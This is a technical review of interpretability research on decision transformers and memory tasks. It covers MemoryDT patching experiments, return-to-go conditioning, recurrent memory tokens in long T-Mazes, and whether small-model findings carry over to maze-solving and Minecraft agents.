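The patching results are evidence about whether MemoryDT carries the cue to S9 and combines it there with the current view of the targets, or works out the turn at S5 and carries only the answer. The requested return is also available at S5 because a return token comes before every observation.

The model could plausibly work out at S5 which way to turn. *From memories to maps* (2025) found that transformers trained to learn new planning tasks from their context tended to store intermediate computations in memory tokens and use them at decision time. Those models faced different tasks, but they show that a transformer can compute a result at an earlier token and retrieve it later.

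If "immediately" means that the information moved in layer 0, MemoryDT probably moved the cue rather than the correct turn. The observation token is a sum of separate vectors for the cue and the targets. A layer-0 head multiplies this sum by a fixed matrix, so apart from LayerNorm's rescaling it can deliver only a linear function of the cue and the layout, and no linear function gives the correct turn. To compute the turn at S5, the network would first need a nonlinear step there, such as the layer-0 MLP. That MLP comes after the layer-0 heads, so its result could leave S5 in layer 1 at the earliest.

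An attention head could be an exception to this argument, because its softmax is also nonlinear. The head computes its attention score from a query at S9, which can depend on the layout, and a key at S5, which can depend on the cue. It could therefore attend strongly to S5 only when the cue and the layout match, so the amount it copies would already reflect the correct turn. Even then, the comparison would happen as the head copies information to S9, and the network would still use the view at the choice point.

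An experimenter could decide between the two methods by patching everything S9 receives from S5 in one episode into another episode, changing nothing else. The two tests below use the same donor episode, which has a ball cue, the key on the left and the ball on the right, and where the correct turn is to the right. All the episodes have a request of about 0.9, and none uses the look-back layout.

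| Receiving episode | Usual turn | If S5 supplies the cue | If S5 supplies the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key cue, ball left, key right | Right | Left | Right |
| Ball cue, ball left, key right | Left | Left | Right |

In the first test, the donor and receiving episodes have different cues but the same correct turn. If the patch delivers a ball cue, the model combines it with the ball on its left and turns left. If the patch delivers a finished decision, that decision is to turn right, so nothing changes. In the second test, the cues are the same but the correct turns differ, so only a patched decision would change the model's turn. A mixed result would suggest that the model uses both methods, or that the first view of the targets still has some influence at the end. Bloom's cue patch and the edits to the cue feature can't distinguish the two methods.

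### What a finished circuit looks like

Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, traced a complete mechanism in a comparable memory task. They adapted a test of human working memory in which a person tracks two stored symbols. The transformer reads a series of entries, each with an instruction ("store" or "ignore"), the name of one of two registers, a symbol and an answer. The answer is "same" if the symbol matches the one already in that register and "different" otherwise. The new symbol then replaces the old one if the instruction is "store".

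Their model had two layers with two heads each, and no MLPs or LayerNorm. After training on 100,000 sequences, it answered every test question correctly.

The mechanism has two stages. In layer 0, the heads gather the parts of each entry at the position of its symbol, and 85.8% of their attention stays within the entry. In layer 1, the heads put 70.2% of their attention on the entry that last stored something in the relevant register, and only 0.4% on entries marked "ignore". The key at each earlier entry encodes the entry's register and whether its symbol was stored, and the heads match these keys with the query at the current entry, which specifies a register.

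Traylor and colleagues tested this explanation with path patching. When they changed a "store" instruction to "ignore" and let the change affect only the layer-1 keys of that entry, attention moved away from the entry in every case. They also changed the register in the current question and let the change affect only the query. Attention moved to the entry for the other register, and the model's answer changed to match in every case.

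For each step, these experiments identify which layer sends the information, which layer receives it, and whether it arrives through the key or the query. A similar account of MemoryDT would show which head attends from S9 to S5, what makes it attend there, which component combines its output with the layout, and where the requested return enters the computation. So far, there is good evidence only for where the cue's route starts and ends, and for one MLP on the return's route.

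MemoryDT's attention heads could compare the cue with the targets without an MLP, even if an MLP later adjusts the result for the requested return. Traylor and colleagues' model had no MLPs, yet it could decide whether two symbols matched. With only two possible symbols, that decision is an exclusive-or, which requires a nonlinearity. The softmax in the model's attention heads must have supplied it.

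Even a complete circuit for one trained network may not describe another. Traylor and colleagues retrained their model from 20 random starting points. Five reached perfect accuracy, and the rest scored between 94% and 99.99%. Three of the five perfect models quickly came to pass both patching tests on every example. Many of the others failed the tests, with scores as low as 49%, even though they answered nearly all the questions correctly. They had probably learned a different strategy from the same data. An experimenter who found MemoryDT's circuit would need to retrain the model several times before claiming that decision transformers generally solve this task that way.

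### The promised circuit analysis

In his first post on MemoryDT, Bloom planned to explain all of the model's main behaviours and check the explanations with path patching. He then hoped to edit the mechanism, for example to make the model look back before every choice, or respond to the requested return only when the cue was a key. Such edits would be a demanding test of those explanations, because they require predicting behaviour the model never learned.

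The next post did not contain the analysis. Bloom and Bailey listed it among their main aims for future work, along with explaining why the turn sometimes fails to reverse and how the model uses the requested return. The project's documentation, *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, also leaves causal scrubbing for later. This stricter method tests a proposed circuit by replacing each activation with one from another input that the proposal treats as equivalent.

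By the time of his progress report on Manifund, Bloom had switched to training sparse autoencoders on language models. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into many simpler features. He switched after slow progress on the gridworld models and discussions with his funders and other researchers. *Regranting in 2026*, a later review of the same grant, credits the grant with SAE Lens, a software library that came out of the new work.

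Bailey left the project too. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* (2024), he wrote that Bloom had done almost all the analysis in their joint post, while he himself had mainly done engineering and produced or improved many of the figures. He had since taken a job with the British government's AI task force.

No finished circuit appears in the two MemoryDT posts, the documentation or the grant report. Bloom's negative results might have helped others continue the work, but he described them only in general terms, so it is unclear which heads he tested or how widely distributed he found the processing to be.

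The work would be easier to resume now with *DT-Circuits* (sadhumitha-s, 2026), a toolkit for decision transformers on MiniGrid that includes direct logit attribution for individual heads, path patching and an automated search for circuits. Its overview also describes a small demonstration model but doesn't report a circuit for MemoryDT.

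## Do decision transformers trained on other tasks read their tokens in the same way?

MemoryDT and the one-layer model are small networks from one project, so other decision transformers may work differently. Researchers have studied some that control simulated robots, play Atari games or move through the shooter *Doom*. They mostly inspected attention weights or measured behaviour, and did not trace a past observation or a requested return all the way to an action. Their results suggest that attention to important past events is common, but that the requested return's influence varies widely with the task and the recordings.

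### Looking back at the key

The task most similar to the memory task is Key-to-Door, a gridworld from the original 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the agent picked up the key. Chen and colleagues trained a decision transformer on 10,000 episodes of random moves, with the whole episode in its context. It succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% for random moves.

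They then modified the model to predict returns as well as actions, including the first return, which the user normally supplies. Its estimate of the chance of a reward changed during the episode. In one successful episode, its attention concentrated near the steps where the agent picked up the key and reached the door.

This resembles MemoryDT's attention to S5, but the modified model also had to predict returns. A model needs information about the key to predict whether the door will bring a reward, but not to choose a move in the last room, because an agent with the key should walk to the door and an agent without it can't earn anything. The attention to the key may therefore serve only the return prediction, whereas the correct turn in the memory task depends on the cue.

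### Little attention to the requested return

*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) examined an ordinary decision transformer that controls Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Ant earns reward throughout the episode, so its return-to-go should fall as it moves and end at zero. The return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line to well below zero, whatever return was requested, because the robot kept earning reward after it had reached the requested total.

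Tanaka and colleagues then averaged the first layer's attention from the observation token that predicts the action. Most of it went to observations and little to returns, although they showed this as a heat map without percentages. They argue that because attention weights must sum to one, more weight on observations leaves less for returns, so little information about the requested return reaches the action.

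Attention weights sum to 1, which explains the trade-off but not why training favoured observations. A small weight can still have a large effect. If a token's copied vector would add 20 to a logit at full weight, a weight of 0.05 contributes 1, while a weight of 0.95 on tokens whose vectors would add 0.5 contributes 0.475. In MemoryDT's layer 0, head 0, observation tokens don't attend to the returns, yet changing the requested return still reverses the model's turn.

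The behavioural results also suggest that the request has more influence than the attention map implies. Tanaka and colleagues tested seven evenly spaced requests within the range of each dataset, rescaled so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 100. These are the average gaps between requested and achieved returns over four robots, calculated from their results:

| Source of the recordings | Ordinary decision transformer | Return-aligned version |
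|---|---|---|
| An agent's training history | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| A mixture of medium-level and expert agents | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| One medium-level agent | 28.5 | 20.0 |

A model that ignored the request could not get below 28.6 on this measure. It would do best by earning 50 every time, with errors of 50, 33.3, 16.7, 0, 16.7, 33.3 and 50, which average 28.6. The ordinary model scored 23.2 for Ant in the first group, only slightly better, but 7.2 for another robot, HalfCheetah. The attention map comes from Ant, the least responsive of the four.

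The third row suggests that both the recordings and the architecture matter. When the recordings all come from one agent, the return does little to help predict which action that agent took, so the model gains little in training from using it. Even the return-aligned version had an error of 36.3 for HalfCheetah in this group, against 36.9 for the ordinary model.

The return-aligned version takes the returns out of the main sequence and brings them back in two ways. An extra attention step lets observation and action tokens attend only to returns. A separate step scales and shifts each observation and action token by amounts computed from the return at the same timestep. Tanaka and colleagues report that the full design reduced the error by 44.6% on the robots and 65.5% on Atari. (Their introduction gives 54.9% and 34.4%, which fit their tables less well.)

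For Ant, the scaling step alone cut the error to 0.19 of its original size, the extra attention alone to 0.42, and both together to 0.15. The scaling step was also more effective than the extra attention on the other three robots. A stronger route for the return clearly helps, but most of the improvement did not require more attention to return tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that too little attention caused the original problem.

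In a later behavioural test, Yang and Zhang (2026, *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*) found less benefit from this design. They varied the requested return over a wider range on nine robot datasets. The root-mean-square error was 21.4 for the ordinary decision transformer, 18.6 for the return-aligned version and 9.0 for their own model. They trained their model with a separate estimate of future reward, and penalised it when a higher requested return led to a worse action.

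These errors can arise because a model ignores the requested return or because it cannot earn it. On recordings from a medium-level HalfCheetah agent, the ordinary model's best score is 42.6 and its error is 29.2. If the requests ran evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always scored 42.6 would have an error of 29.8, and one that matched every request up to 42.6 and scored 42.6 on all higher requests would have an error of 25.1. The ordinary model is closer to ignoring the request, as Yang and Zhang concluded from its nearly constant behaviour. Their model has a lower error of 12.4, partly because its best score is higher, at 65.3. With the same evenly spaced requests, matching every request up to that score would give an error of 11.8.

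Yang and Zhang also added a small convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens before attention. On the medium-level recordings, it cut the average error from 14.2 to 9.2 but hardly changed the best scores. They suggest that it helps attention pick up information from the return token. If so, attention maps could be misleading for another reason, which is that a head could get the return from a neighbouring observation token that already contains it.

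### Does the model need the earlier returns?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that only the latest return token in the context is useful. If three successive returns-to-go are 10, 7 and 5, the agent earned rewards of 3 and then 2, so the earlier returns add only those past rewards to the latest return. In the standard theory of partly observed tasks, past observations and actions already give the best available estimate of the agent's situation, so past rewards add nothing to it. The argument fails if rewards reveal something that the observations don't. Wang and colleagues also accept that a redundant reward signal can sometimes make learning easier.

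Their modified model passes only observations and actions through the transformer, which shortens the input from 3K tokens to 2K. The latest return R enters at the end, where a linear layer turns it into a scale γ(R) and a shift β(R) for each entry of the normalised output x:

x′ = (1 + γ(R)) × x + β(R)

The model then predicts the action from x′. On nine robot datasets, where a score of 100 is expert level, this design beat the ordinary decision transformer by 0.5 to 31.1 points, with an average gain of 7.7.

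Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to better use of attention. They averaged attention over the first 1,000 steps in two robot tasks and found that it was scattered in the ordinary model but concentrated on recent tokens in theirs. The latest observation is enough to choose an action in these tasks, so they consider it more efficient to focus on recent tokens.

Another of their experiments weakens this explanation. They kept the ordinary design but masked every return token except the latest, and scores changed by only −0.7 to +1.5 points. The earlier returns were nearly useless on these tasks, as the theory predicts, but they also did almost no harm, so most of the gain must come from another part of the new design, probably how it feeds the latest return into the model.

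In MemoryDT, all nine return tokens contain the same number. Wang and colleagues point out that a constant return acts like a goal, so a single copy is enough. They tested a similar case with the tile-sliding game 2048, giving a reward only for making a 128 tile. The ordinary, masked and modified models all scored 0.93. In an earlier test, Chen and colleagues moved all of a hopping robot's reward to the final step, which also keeps the return constant until then. Scores on three datasets fell slightly, from 107.6 to 107.3, from 67.6 to 60.7 and from 82.7 to 78.5.

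But a trained network may use redundant tokens. When the requested return is 0, some of MemoryDT's tokens attend to R7, although later return tokens repeat its value. The network could read the request from any copy, or use a return token to hold other information. Bloom's return patch changed all nine tokens together, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. Masking the earlier returns in the trained MemoryDT would test whether it relies on them. If it does, retraining it with the mask would show whether it can learn the task without them.

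The modified design could also make the memory task easier to analyse. The transformer could compute the winning turn and store it in one entry of x, positive for right and negative for left. Multiplying that entry by 1 when the requested return is 0.9 and by −1 when it is 0 would then reverse the turn when the user asks for failure. The requested return would act only at this one known step, whereas in MemoryDT its effect passes through several layers.

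### Attention to actions and the geometry of embeddings

Some evidence from *Doom* suggests that other decision transformers attend to past actions, as MemoryDT does. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (Moodley, Thambi and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that makes several choices at once, such as whether to turn and whether to attack, with a separate token for each choice. In one episode, several attention heads linked attack tokens to an observation about ten steps earlier, in which the agent fired at an enemy. In another, heads linked the actions that made up a turn around a corner.

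Moodley and colleagues inspected these patterns without intervening on them. Their action tokens also include an embedding of the current image, so a head that attends to an "attack" token may be using the image instead of the action.

Chen and colleagues had already proposed that a longer context helps the model identify which policy produced the recording, an idea similar to Bloom's demonstrator hypothesis. On Atari, cutting the context to one timestep lowered the score from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong and from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout, even though each observation contained several recent frames. But the cut removed past observations and returns as well as past actions, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

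*Toward Explainable Offline RL* (Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri, 2025) studied observation embeddings in Elastic Decision Transformers, which adjust how much history they use. It compared a standard model with two versions that had an extra curiosity-based training objective, and related the spread, length and similarity of the embeddings to performance. The strongest correlation, −0.95 between similarity and score on the Walker2d robot, can be reproduced from three points, the averages of the three models. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong from three points about one time in five. The study also made no edits like those that showed MemoryDT's instruction feature affects its turn.

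### Tasks that need little memory

In the robot tasks, a model gains little from attending to distant tokens, because the current observation is nearly sufficient to choose an action. *Decision ConvFormer* (2023) reports that models trained on such tasks learn to attend to a fixed stretch of recent tokens. Its model replaces attention with a filter that combines recent tokens using the same weights for every input. In Yang and Zhang's comparison, this model outscored the ordinary decision transformer on eight of nine robot datasets. A short filter would work poorly in the memory task, because S5 is twelve tokens before S9 and the cue would have to pass through several layers to reach S9.

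Frequent rewards may also make the return token less useful. A robot's current speed and posture already indicate how well the recorded agent was doing, so the return helps less in predicting the agent's next action. At MemoryDT's choice point, the view is the same whether the recorded agent went on to succeed or fail, so training strongly favours using the return to tell the two cases apart.

Averaging attention over an episode can hide a brief but decisive use of memory. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a cue at one step in every hundred, and none at other steps, its average weight on the cue is only 0.009. Bloom avoided this problem by patching activations and measuring the effect on a single choice. An experimenter could do something comparable in Ant by keeping the observations and actions fixed, patching in return activations from a run with a different requested return, and measuring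 how much the predicted movement changes.

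## What carries the cue when the corridor is longer than the context?

MemoryDT can retrieve the cue by attention because its context covers the whole walk. In a 50-step corridor, the first observation would drop out of the context long before the agent had to turn. A decision transformer computes each action only from the tokens in its context. If those tokens are the same in two episodes, its action probabilities are the same too, even if one episode began with a key and the other with a ball.

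Suppose the context at the choice point is the same after either cue, and the model turns left with probability p and right with probability 1 − p. If each turn is correct half the time, its success rate is (p + (1 − p))/2 = 1/2, whatever p is. To do better, the agent needs either a memory that outlasts the context or something in the context that still depends on the cue.

### Memory tokens that link segments

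Cherepanov, Staroverov and colleagues added such a memory to a decision transformer in *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (first posted in 2023, published at ICLR 2026). Their model, RATE, splits an episode into segments of K timesteps and processes them in order. It places a small set of vectors, the memory tokens, both before and after each segment's 3K ordinary tokens. Because of the causal mask, the ordinary tokens can read only the first copy, while the second can read the whole segment. The network's output at the second copy becomes the new memory. An extra attention step, the Memory Retention Valve, filters the new memory using queries from the old one, and the result goes to the next segment.

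In an eight-step episode with segments of three steps, the memory tokens after the first segment can copy the cue from the first observation. The second segment contains no cue, so the model has to preserve the copy when it updates the memory. In the third segment, the token that predicts the turn can read the cue from the memory tokens at the start of the segment.

RATE can also reuse cached activations from earlier segments, but Cherepanov and colleagues switched this off for the T-Maze, where they found that it interfered with remembering. This left the memory tokens as the only link between segments. In *Memo*, Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2025) built a similar bottleneck into an agent trained online, which carries information from earlier segments to later ones only through summary tokens.

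### A cue hundreds of steps old

The T-Maze is a simpler version of the memory task. The first observation contains the cue, a number that indicates which way to turn at the end of the corridor, and that entry is 0 in every later observation. Cherepanov and colleagues recorded only successful episodes, using a scripted agent that knew the maze. The time limit is two steps more than the corridor's length, so the agent has almost no time for detours, and the steps before the junction should look alike whichever cue the agent saw.

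An ordinary decision transformer and RATE both solved every 90-step episode. At 480 and 900 steps, the decision transformer's success rate was 0.50 and RATE's was 0.90. When trained on episodes of up to 900 steps, RATE still performed well at 9,600 steps.

The decision transformer scored 0.50 because, without the cue, it always made the same turn. Cherepanov and colleagues showed this in a simplified task, with ten runs trained on 90 steps and tested on 180. The correlation between the probability of the correct action after one cue and the probability after the other was −0.97 for the decision transformer and 0.80 for RATE. A model that ignored the cue would have a correlation of −1, because if it were correct with probability p after one cue, it would be correct with probability 1 − p after the other.

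They also replaced RATE's memory tokens with random noise in a model with three segments of 30 steps. The agent still reached the junction, but its success rate fell to 50%, which is good evidence that the memory tokens carry the cue needed to choose the turn. A stricter test would be to swap the tokens between two episodes with different cues, which should reverse the turn, but Cherepanov and colleagues don't report one.

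The valve seems to matter in long corridors. After training on 150 steps, RATE scored 0.90 at 900 steps with the valve and 0.61 without it. Cherepanov and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much memory survives each update, but it says nothing about this model. With m memory tokens and an alignment constant α of at most 1, the guaranteed fraction is

1 − √(2(1 − α/m))

For the ten memory tokens in the T-Maze settings, the bound is at most 1 − √1.8 = −0.34. It is positive only with a single memory token, so the evidence for the valve comes from the measured success rates.

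The paper's attention maps are weaker evidence than its success rates. They show both models on a T-Maze with an eight-step corridor. According to the text, the decision transformer attends to recent tokens and loses the early cue. But the caption says it was trained on full eight-step trajectories, so the cue should still be in its context. If the caption is right, a short context can't explain the weak attention to the first observation. The model presumably solves this corridor, as it does others of its training length, so it may use the cue through a small attention weight or through intermediate tokens. If the text is right, the map must come from a model with a shorter context than the caption implies.

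Cherepanov and colleagues also tested MiniGrid-Memory, the task closest to MemoryDT's. Their agent sees only a 3 by 3 area, starts at a random point in the corridor and must first visit the room with the cue. They trained on 10,000 recordings from maps of 41 by 41 squares and tested on maps from 11 by 11 to 501 by 501. RATE's returns stayed high throughout. A Transformer-XL, which caches activations from earlier segments but has no memory tokens, also did well on average, though less consistently. The paper shows the decision transformer's returns only as a curve.

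This result is weaker evidence about the memory tokens than the T-Maze result, because the recordings come from a trained agent that may have moved differently after different cues. The tests also allowed up to 500 steps, which leaves time for detours in shorter corridors.

### Clues that remain in the context

In a third task, set in the shooter *Doom*, information about a cue can remain after the cue has gone. The agent loses health in a room full of acid, where a red or green pillar disappears after 45 steps. Items of the pillar's colour restore health and give a reward of 1, while items of the other colour reduce health.

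Cherepanov and colleagues trained models on the first 90 steps of episodes and compared their returns in steps 0–89 and 90–179. In red-pillar episodes, the decision transformer's return fell by nearly half once the pillar had left its context, while the models with memory remained stable. A separate comparison over whole episodes included a decision transformer that received the pillar's colour as an extra input:

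| Model | Return, red pillar | Return, green pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 7.2 | 42.3 |
| RATE | 38.2 | 44.7 |
| Decision transformer told the colour | 55.3 | 57.2 |

The decision transformer's score with a green pillar probably doesn't reflect memory. A model that collected green items by default would do well in green episodes and badly in red ones, as this model did.

An agent could also infer the colour from the items it had recently collected. Cherepanov and colleagues consider this strategy unstable, because one wrong item puts misleading evidence into the context. If an agent copied the colour of its last item but switched by mistake 5% of the time, then after n items it would be collecting the right colour with probability (1 + 0.9ⁿ)/2, which is about 67% after ten.

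The return tokens may also reveal the pillar's colour. Cherepanov and colleagues hid health and rewards from the observations to avoid revealing it, but a decision transformer's return-to-go normally falls by each reward it receives. A drop of about 1 after the agent collects a red item would therefore show that the pillar was red. If the evaluation updated returns in the usual way, this information was available whenever the context included a recent pickup. The low score with a red pillar suggests that the model made little use of it. MemoryDT's task has no such leak, because the only reward comes at the end.

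### Storing the cue by waiting or turning

An agent can also put the information into its context through its own behaviour. The clearest example is an October 2026 pilot in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues, 2026). The pilot used Transformer-XL agents rather than decision transformers. These agents learned online with PPO, so they could discover any habit that raised their reward.

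Strauss and colleagues wanted to test a mechanism for retrieving old memories. They pretrained agents on a smaller version of the memory task with a context of 64 tokens, then fine-tuned them on MiniGrid-Memory-S17Random with a context of 5. They measured how many training steps the agents needed to reach a mean return of 0.95:

| Agent | Training steps | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed retrieval method | 0.59 million | 6 |
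| Retrieval by absolute position | 0.94 million | 6 |
| No retrieval | 1.38 million | 3 |

The agent without retrieval was slower but still solved the task, even though the cue had left its context before the turn. With a context of 5, it waited for a number of steps that depended on the cue. Its input included an embedding of the current time, so it could infer the cue from its arrival time.

Because the corridor's length varies in this version of the task, a late arrival could mean either a long wait or a long corridor. An agent that knew both the time and its position could tell which. Each step forward adds 1 to both time and distance, so the difference between them stays fixed and shows how long the agent waited. Strauss and colleagues don't say whether their agent used this difference.

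They also removed all positional embeddings and used a context of 3, so that the agent could no longer tell which timestep it was on. The agent instead turned right and back every two steps in a pattern that depended on the cue, so at the choice point it could read the cue from its recent observations. Such a pattern can sustain itself because a recent sideways view prompts the next turn, which produces another sideways view before the old one leaves the context.

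This is evidence that such strategies occur, but not of how common they are. Strauss and colleagues call the paper work in progress, and their evidence for the two habits is one video for each cue. They don't report how many seeds developed either habit, or how long the agent with a context of 3 took to learn. A Transformer-XL's cached activations can also contain information from before its nominal context, so they might have retained part of the cue. The habit changed after Strauss and colleagues removed the embeddings, which suggests that timing mattered, but they also shortened the context.

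A decision transformer would be unlikely to develop such a habit on its own, because it is trained only to match the recorded actions. It could copy the habit if the recorded agent had it. MemoryDT's look-back also brings the cue back into view in later observations.

### Reading a cue out of an explicit memory

Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, prove a limit that explains why waiting and turning work. An agent whose memory can take M values picks the right one of K equally likely targets with probability at most M/K, provided the observation at the junction is independent of the target. With two targets, an agent with no memory (M = 1) is therefore limited to 1/2. The agents in the pilot could exceed this limit because their behaviour made the time or the view at the junction depend on the cue.

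In the Rune T-Maze, an agent cannot use its position or orientation to store the cue, because it cannot observe its position and turning inside the corridor has no effect. An agent without memory scored between 0.41 and 0.51, so a successful agent has to carry the cue internally.

ALER, also posted in October 2026, is another agent trained online with PPO. It combines a recurrent network with ten memory slots. At each step, the agent uses its recurrent state to retrieve a vector from the slots, and a learned gate mixes the two before the agent chooses an action. To find which internal vectors carried the cue, Shchendrigin and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the cue from a vector, for which chance accuracy is 0.5.

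A probe read the cue from the memory slots of three trained agents in a maze with 20 corridors, each 50 steps long. Each corridor shows a new cue that replaces the last. When a new cue appeared, a single write raised the probe's accuracy from 0.52 to 0.99. It stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 along the corridor, so the slots reliably contained the cue.

This doesn't prove that the agent used the slots to choose its turn, because a probe can find information that the network never uses. Probes recovered the previous corridor's cue from the policy's input, although that cue no longer had any bearing on the correct turn. Their accuracy was 0.98 even when the current cue was held fixed. Probes also recovered the current cue from the recurrent state, with an accuracy of 1.00. Accuracy was only 0.60 for the vector retrieved from the slots at the junction but 1.00 for the mixture that the policy receives,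 so the cue probably reached the policy mainly through the recurrent state.

Shchendrigin and colleagues tested use by changing the gate in the trained agents:

| Input to the policy | 20 corridors | Rune T-Maze, simplest rules | Rune T-Maze, hardest rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mixture | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent state only | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Retrieved vector only | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

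Removing the retrieved vector lowered success in all three tasks, so the agents depended on it. The drop in the first column is uncertain because the three agents varied widely. Even without retrieval, the first score is far higher than guessing at 20 junctions would produce, so the recurrent state must have carried much of the cue. A fixed gate also gives the policy an unfamiliar input, which may have caused part of the drop in success.

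### How to check whether behaviour carries the cue

A search for "the head that carries the cue" can fail even when the agent solves the task perfectly. If the agent stores the cue by waiting, the relevant head at the choice point may read only the current time. If it stores the cue by turning, the head may read a recent view of a wall. Patching could identify either head, but an experimenter who expected a stored image of a key might not recognise its function. Forcing the same moves after both cues to obtain a matched pair would erase the stored information, and the agent would appear to have no memory.

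A simple check is to let the agent act freely in many episodes with each cue, then train a classifier to predict the cue from the raw contents of the final context. These include positions, times, actions and returns, but exclude any direct view of the cue. If the classifier's accuracy is above chance, the agent's behaviour may be storing the cue. As with ALER's probes, the next step is to test whether the agent uses it.

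To do this, the experimenter can show the agent one cue and then force it to follow the moves and waits recorded after the other. These are the predictions for a layout with the key on the left and the ball on the right, provided that the original cue has left the context:

| Cue shown | Moves and waits taken from | Turn if the cue is stored internally | Turn if the cue is stored in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
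| Key | A key episode | Left | Left |
| Key | A ball episode | Left | Right |
| Ball | A key episode | Right | Left |
| Ball | A ball episode | Right | Right |

The first and last rows are controls for the effect of forcing the agent's moves. In the middle rows, a reversed turn is much stronger evidence than a drop in success, because success could drop if the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. If the turn reverses, changing the time embeddings, action tokens and recent observations one at a time would show which of them the agent reads.

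Only the last column is possible for an ordinary decision transformer, because nothing outside the context can affect the turn. On its standard route, MemoryDT makes the same moves after either cue, so its behaviour cannot carry the cue to the choice point.

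## How far do the small-model findings carry over to larger agents?

MemoryDT has over a million parameters, and its input specifies exactly which object is on each square. Larger agents usually work from camera or game images and meet far more varied situations. The methods could carry over to these agents, and might still work even where the findings differ. The general patterns could also carry over, including a direction that represents the cue, movement of cue information in the first layer, and behaviour that switches with a conditioning token such as the requested return. The particular circuit could carry over too, with the same kinds of heads and MLPs performing the same functions. Later studies of other agents give good support for the methods carrying over, mixed support for the patterns and none for the circuit.

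### Do other networks represent facts as directions?

The closest parallel to MemoryDT's instruction feature comes from transformers that solve mazes. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) studies two models of about 19 million parameters, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which differ mainly in how they encode a token's position. Each reads a text list of the open connections between neighbouring squares, with a semicolon after each connection, and then writes the shortest path from a start to a target. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%.

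Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after the first layer, then used decision trees to find which features showed that a given connection was present. Terry had one direction for each connection, while Stan had two, one specific to the connection and one that was much the same at every semicolon. When the experimenters switched these features on or off, the models could produce paths that fitted the altered maze, even though the text had not changed. This supports the general idea behind Bloom and Bailey's direct edits in a larger model with a different kind of input.

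The edits were less straightforward than in MemoryDT. A direction can predict a fact well and still be a poor one to edit. Earlier researchers failed to change a maze model's behaviour by editing directions found with linear probes, and Spies and colleagues suggest that in a model like Stan, such an edit would also disturb the general semicolon feature.

They also found it easier to switch a connection on than off. We wouldn't expect this from the MemoryDT results, because MemoryDT's cue is always a key or a ball and each edit replaces one with the other, whereas an absent connection has no such opposite.

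The two studies also differ in how closely the effects of editing the input match those of editing the features. In MemoryDT, adding decoys to the input and changing the instruction feature directly had similar effects. The maze models handled extra connections when the experimenters activated the features for them, but failed when the text listed the same connections, which made the input longer than in training. So an edit inside a network may succeed even when the network can't handle the corresponding input.

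### When does the information move?

The maze models also move information in their first layer. At each semicolon, three of Stan's eight first-layer heads and all four of Terry's attend to the squares just named, usually one or three tokens back. To test whether these heads build the connection features, Spies and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over 500 examples without the connection. This changed the features, and different heads affected the features for different parts of the maze.

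This resembles the early movement of MemoryDT's cue, but the destination differs. The maze model's attention heads gather nearby facts at a semicolon, where later layers can use them. Bloom's patching result suggests that MemoryDT moves the cue directly from the first observation to the token whose output determines the turn.

*From memories to maps* gives a stronger reason not to generalise from MemoryDT. Fang and Rajan trained a transformer with three layers, like MemoryDT, but twice as wide. It reads a record of exploration in an unfamiliar environment, with one token for each transition (a state, an action, the next state and the reward). A final query token gives the agent's current state, and the model predicts the best action without being given a requested return. Each environment has new random vectors for its states, so the model must work out the layout from the record.

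Some of the environments are mazes shaped like a binary tree. In the test maze, the best action is to move to a left or right child at only 6 of the 127 states, all on the route from the root to the reward. To find out what information the model uses at those states, Fang and Rajan restricted the query token's attention in the last layer to transitions involving the current state. This did not change the model's output. The original record of those transitions shows where each local move leads, but not which branch leads to a distant reward, so the model must already have computed that in an earlier layer.

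They then restricted attention further and found that transitions on the route to the reward were enough for the model to choose correctly, whether the recorded move went towards the reward or away from it. Other transitions involving the same state made its predictions worse.

Moves away from the reward are especially informative because the recorded action may not reveal the opposite move. For example, if the agent moved up from a left child to the current state, the recorded action is "go to parent", which doesn't reveal that the opposite move is "go left". Yet a linear decoder could recover the opposite move from the token's internal vector, along with whether the transition lay on the route to the reward. These tokens therefore hold computed results as well as raw experience. The attention test is less conclusive about where the model gets its answer, because information could still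 have reached the query token in the first two layers.

In a second set of environments, 5 by 5 grids, the same architecture learned a different strategy. Decoders could recover positions and the angle to the goal from both the query and the memory tokens by the model's second layer. Blocking the query's attention in that layer to tokens near the current state or the goal harmed predictions, but doing so in the first or third layer did not.

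These results limit how far the early-movement pattern generalizes. In MemoryDT, the cue information seems to move out of its original token before much processing, whereas Fang and Rajan's model processes the record first and retrieves from it later. The tasks may explain the difference. A key or ball has the same meaning wherever the targets are, but whether a recorded move is useful depends on where the reward is.

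### Reading the memory of a Minecraft agent

Video PreTraining (VPT) is a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters. A convolutional network processes each game image, then passes the result to a transformer with four layers of 16 heads. VPT learned first from 70,000 hours of human play, then through reinforcement learning that rewarded progress towards a diamond pickaxe. VPT takes three to ten minutes to make one, but its memory covers only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) looked for clues to how it keeps track of such a long task.

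Across all 64 heads, the strongest attention went to the last three or four frames and to a few earlier key-frames. The key-frames included ones in which the agent had just destroyed a block or received the message for making a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues suggested that key-frames indicate which stage of the task the agent has reached, but called this speculative.

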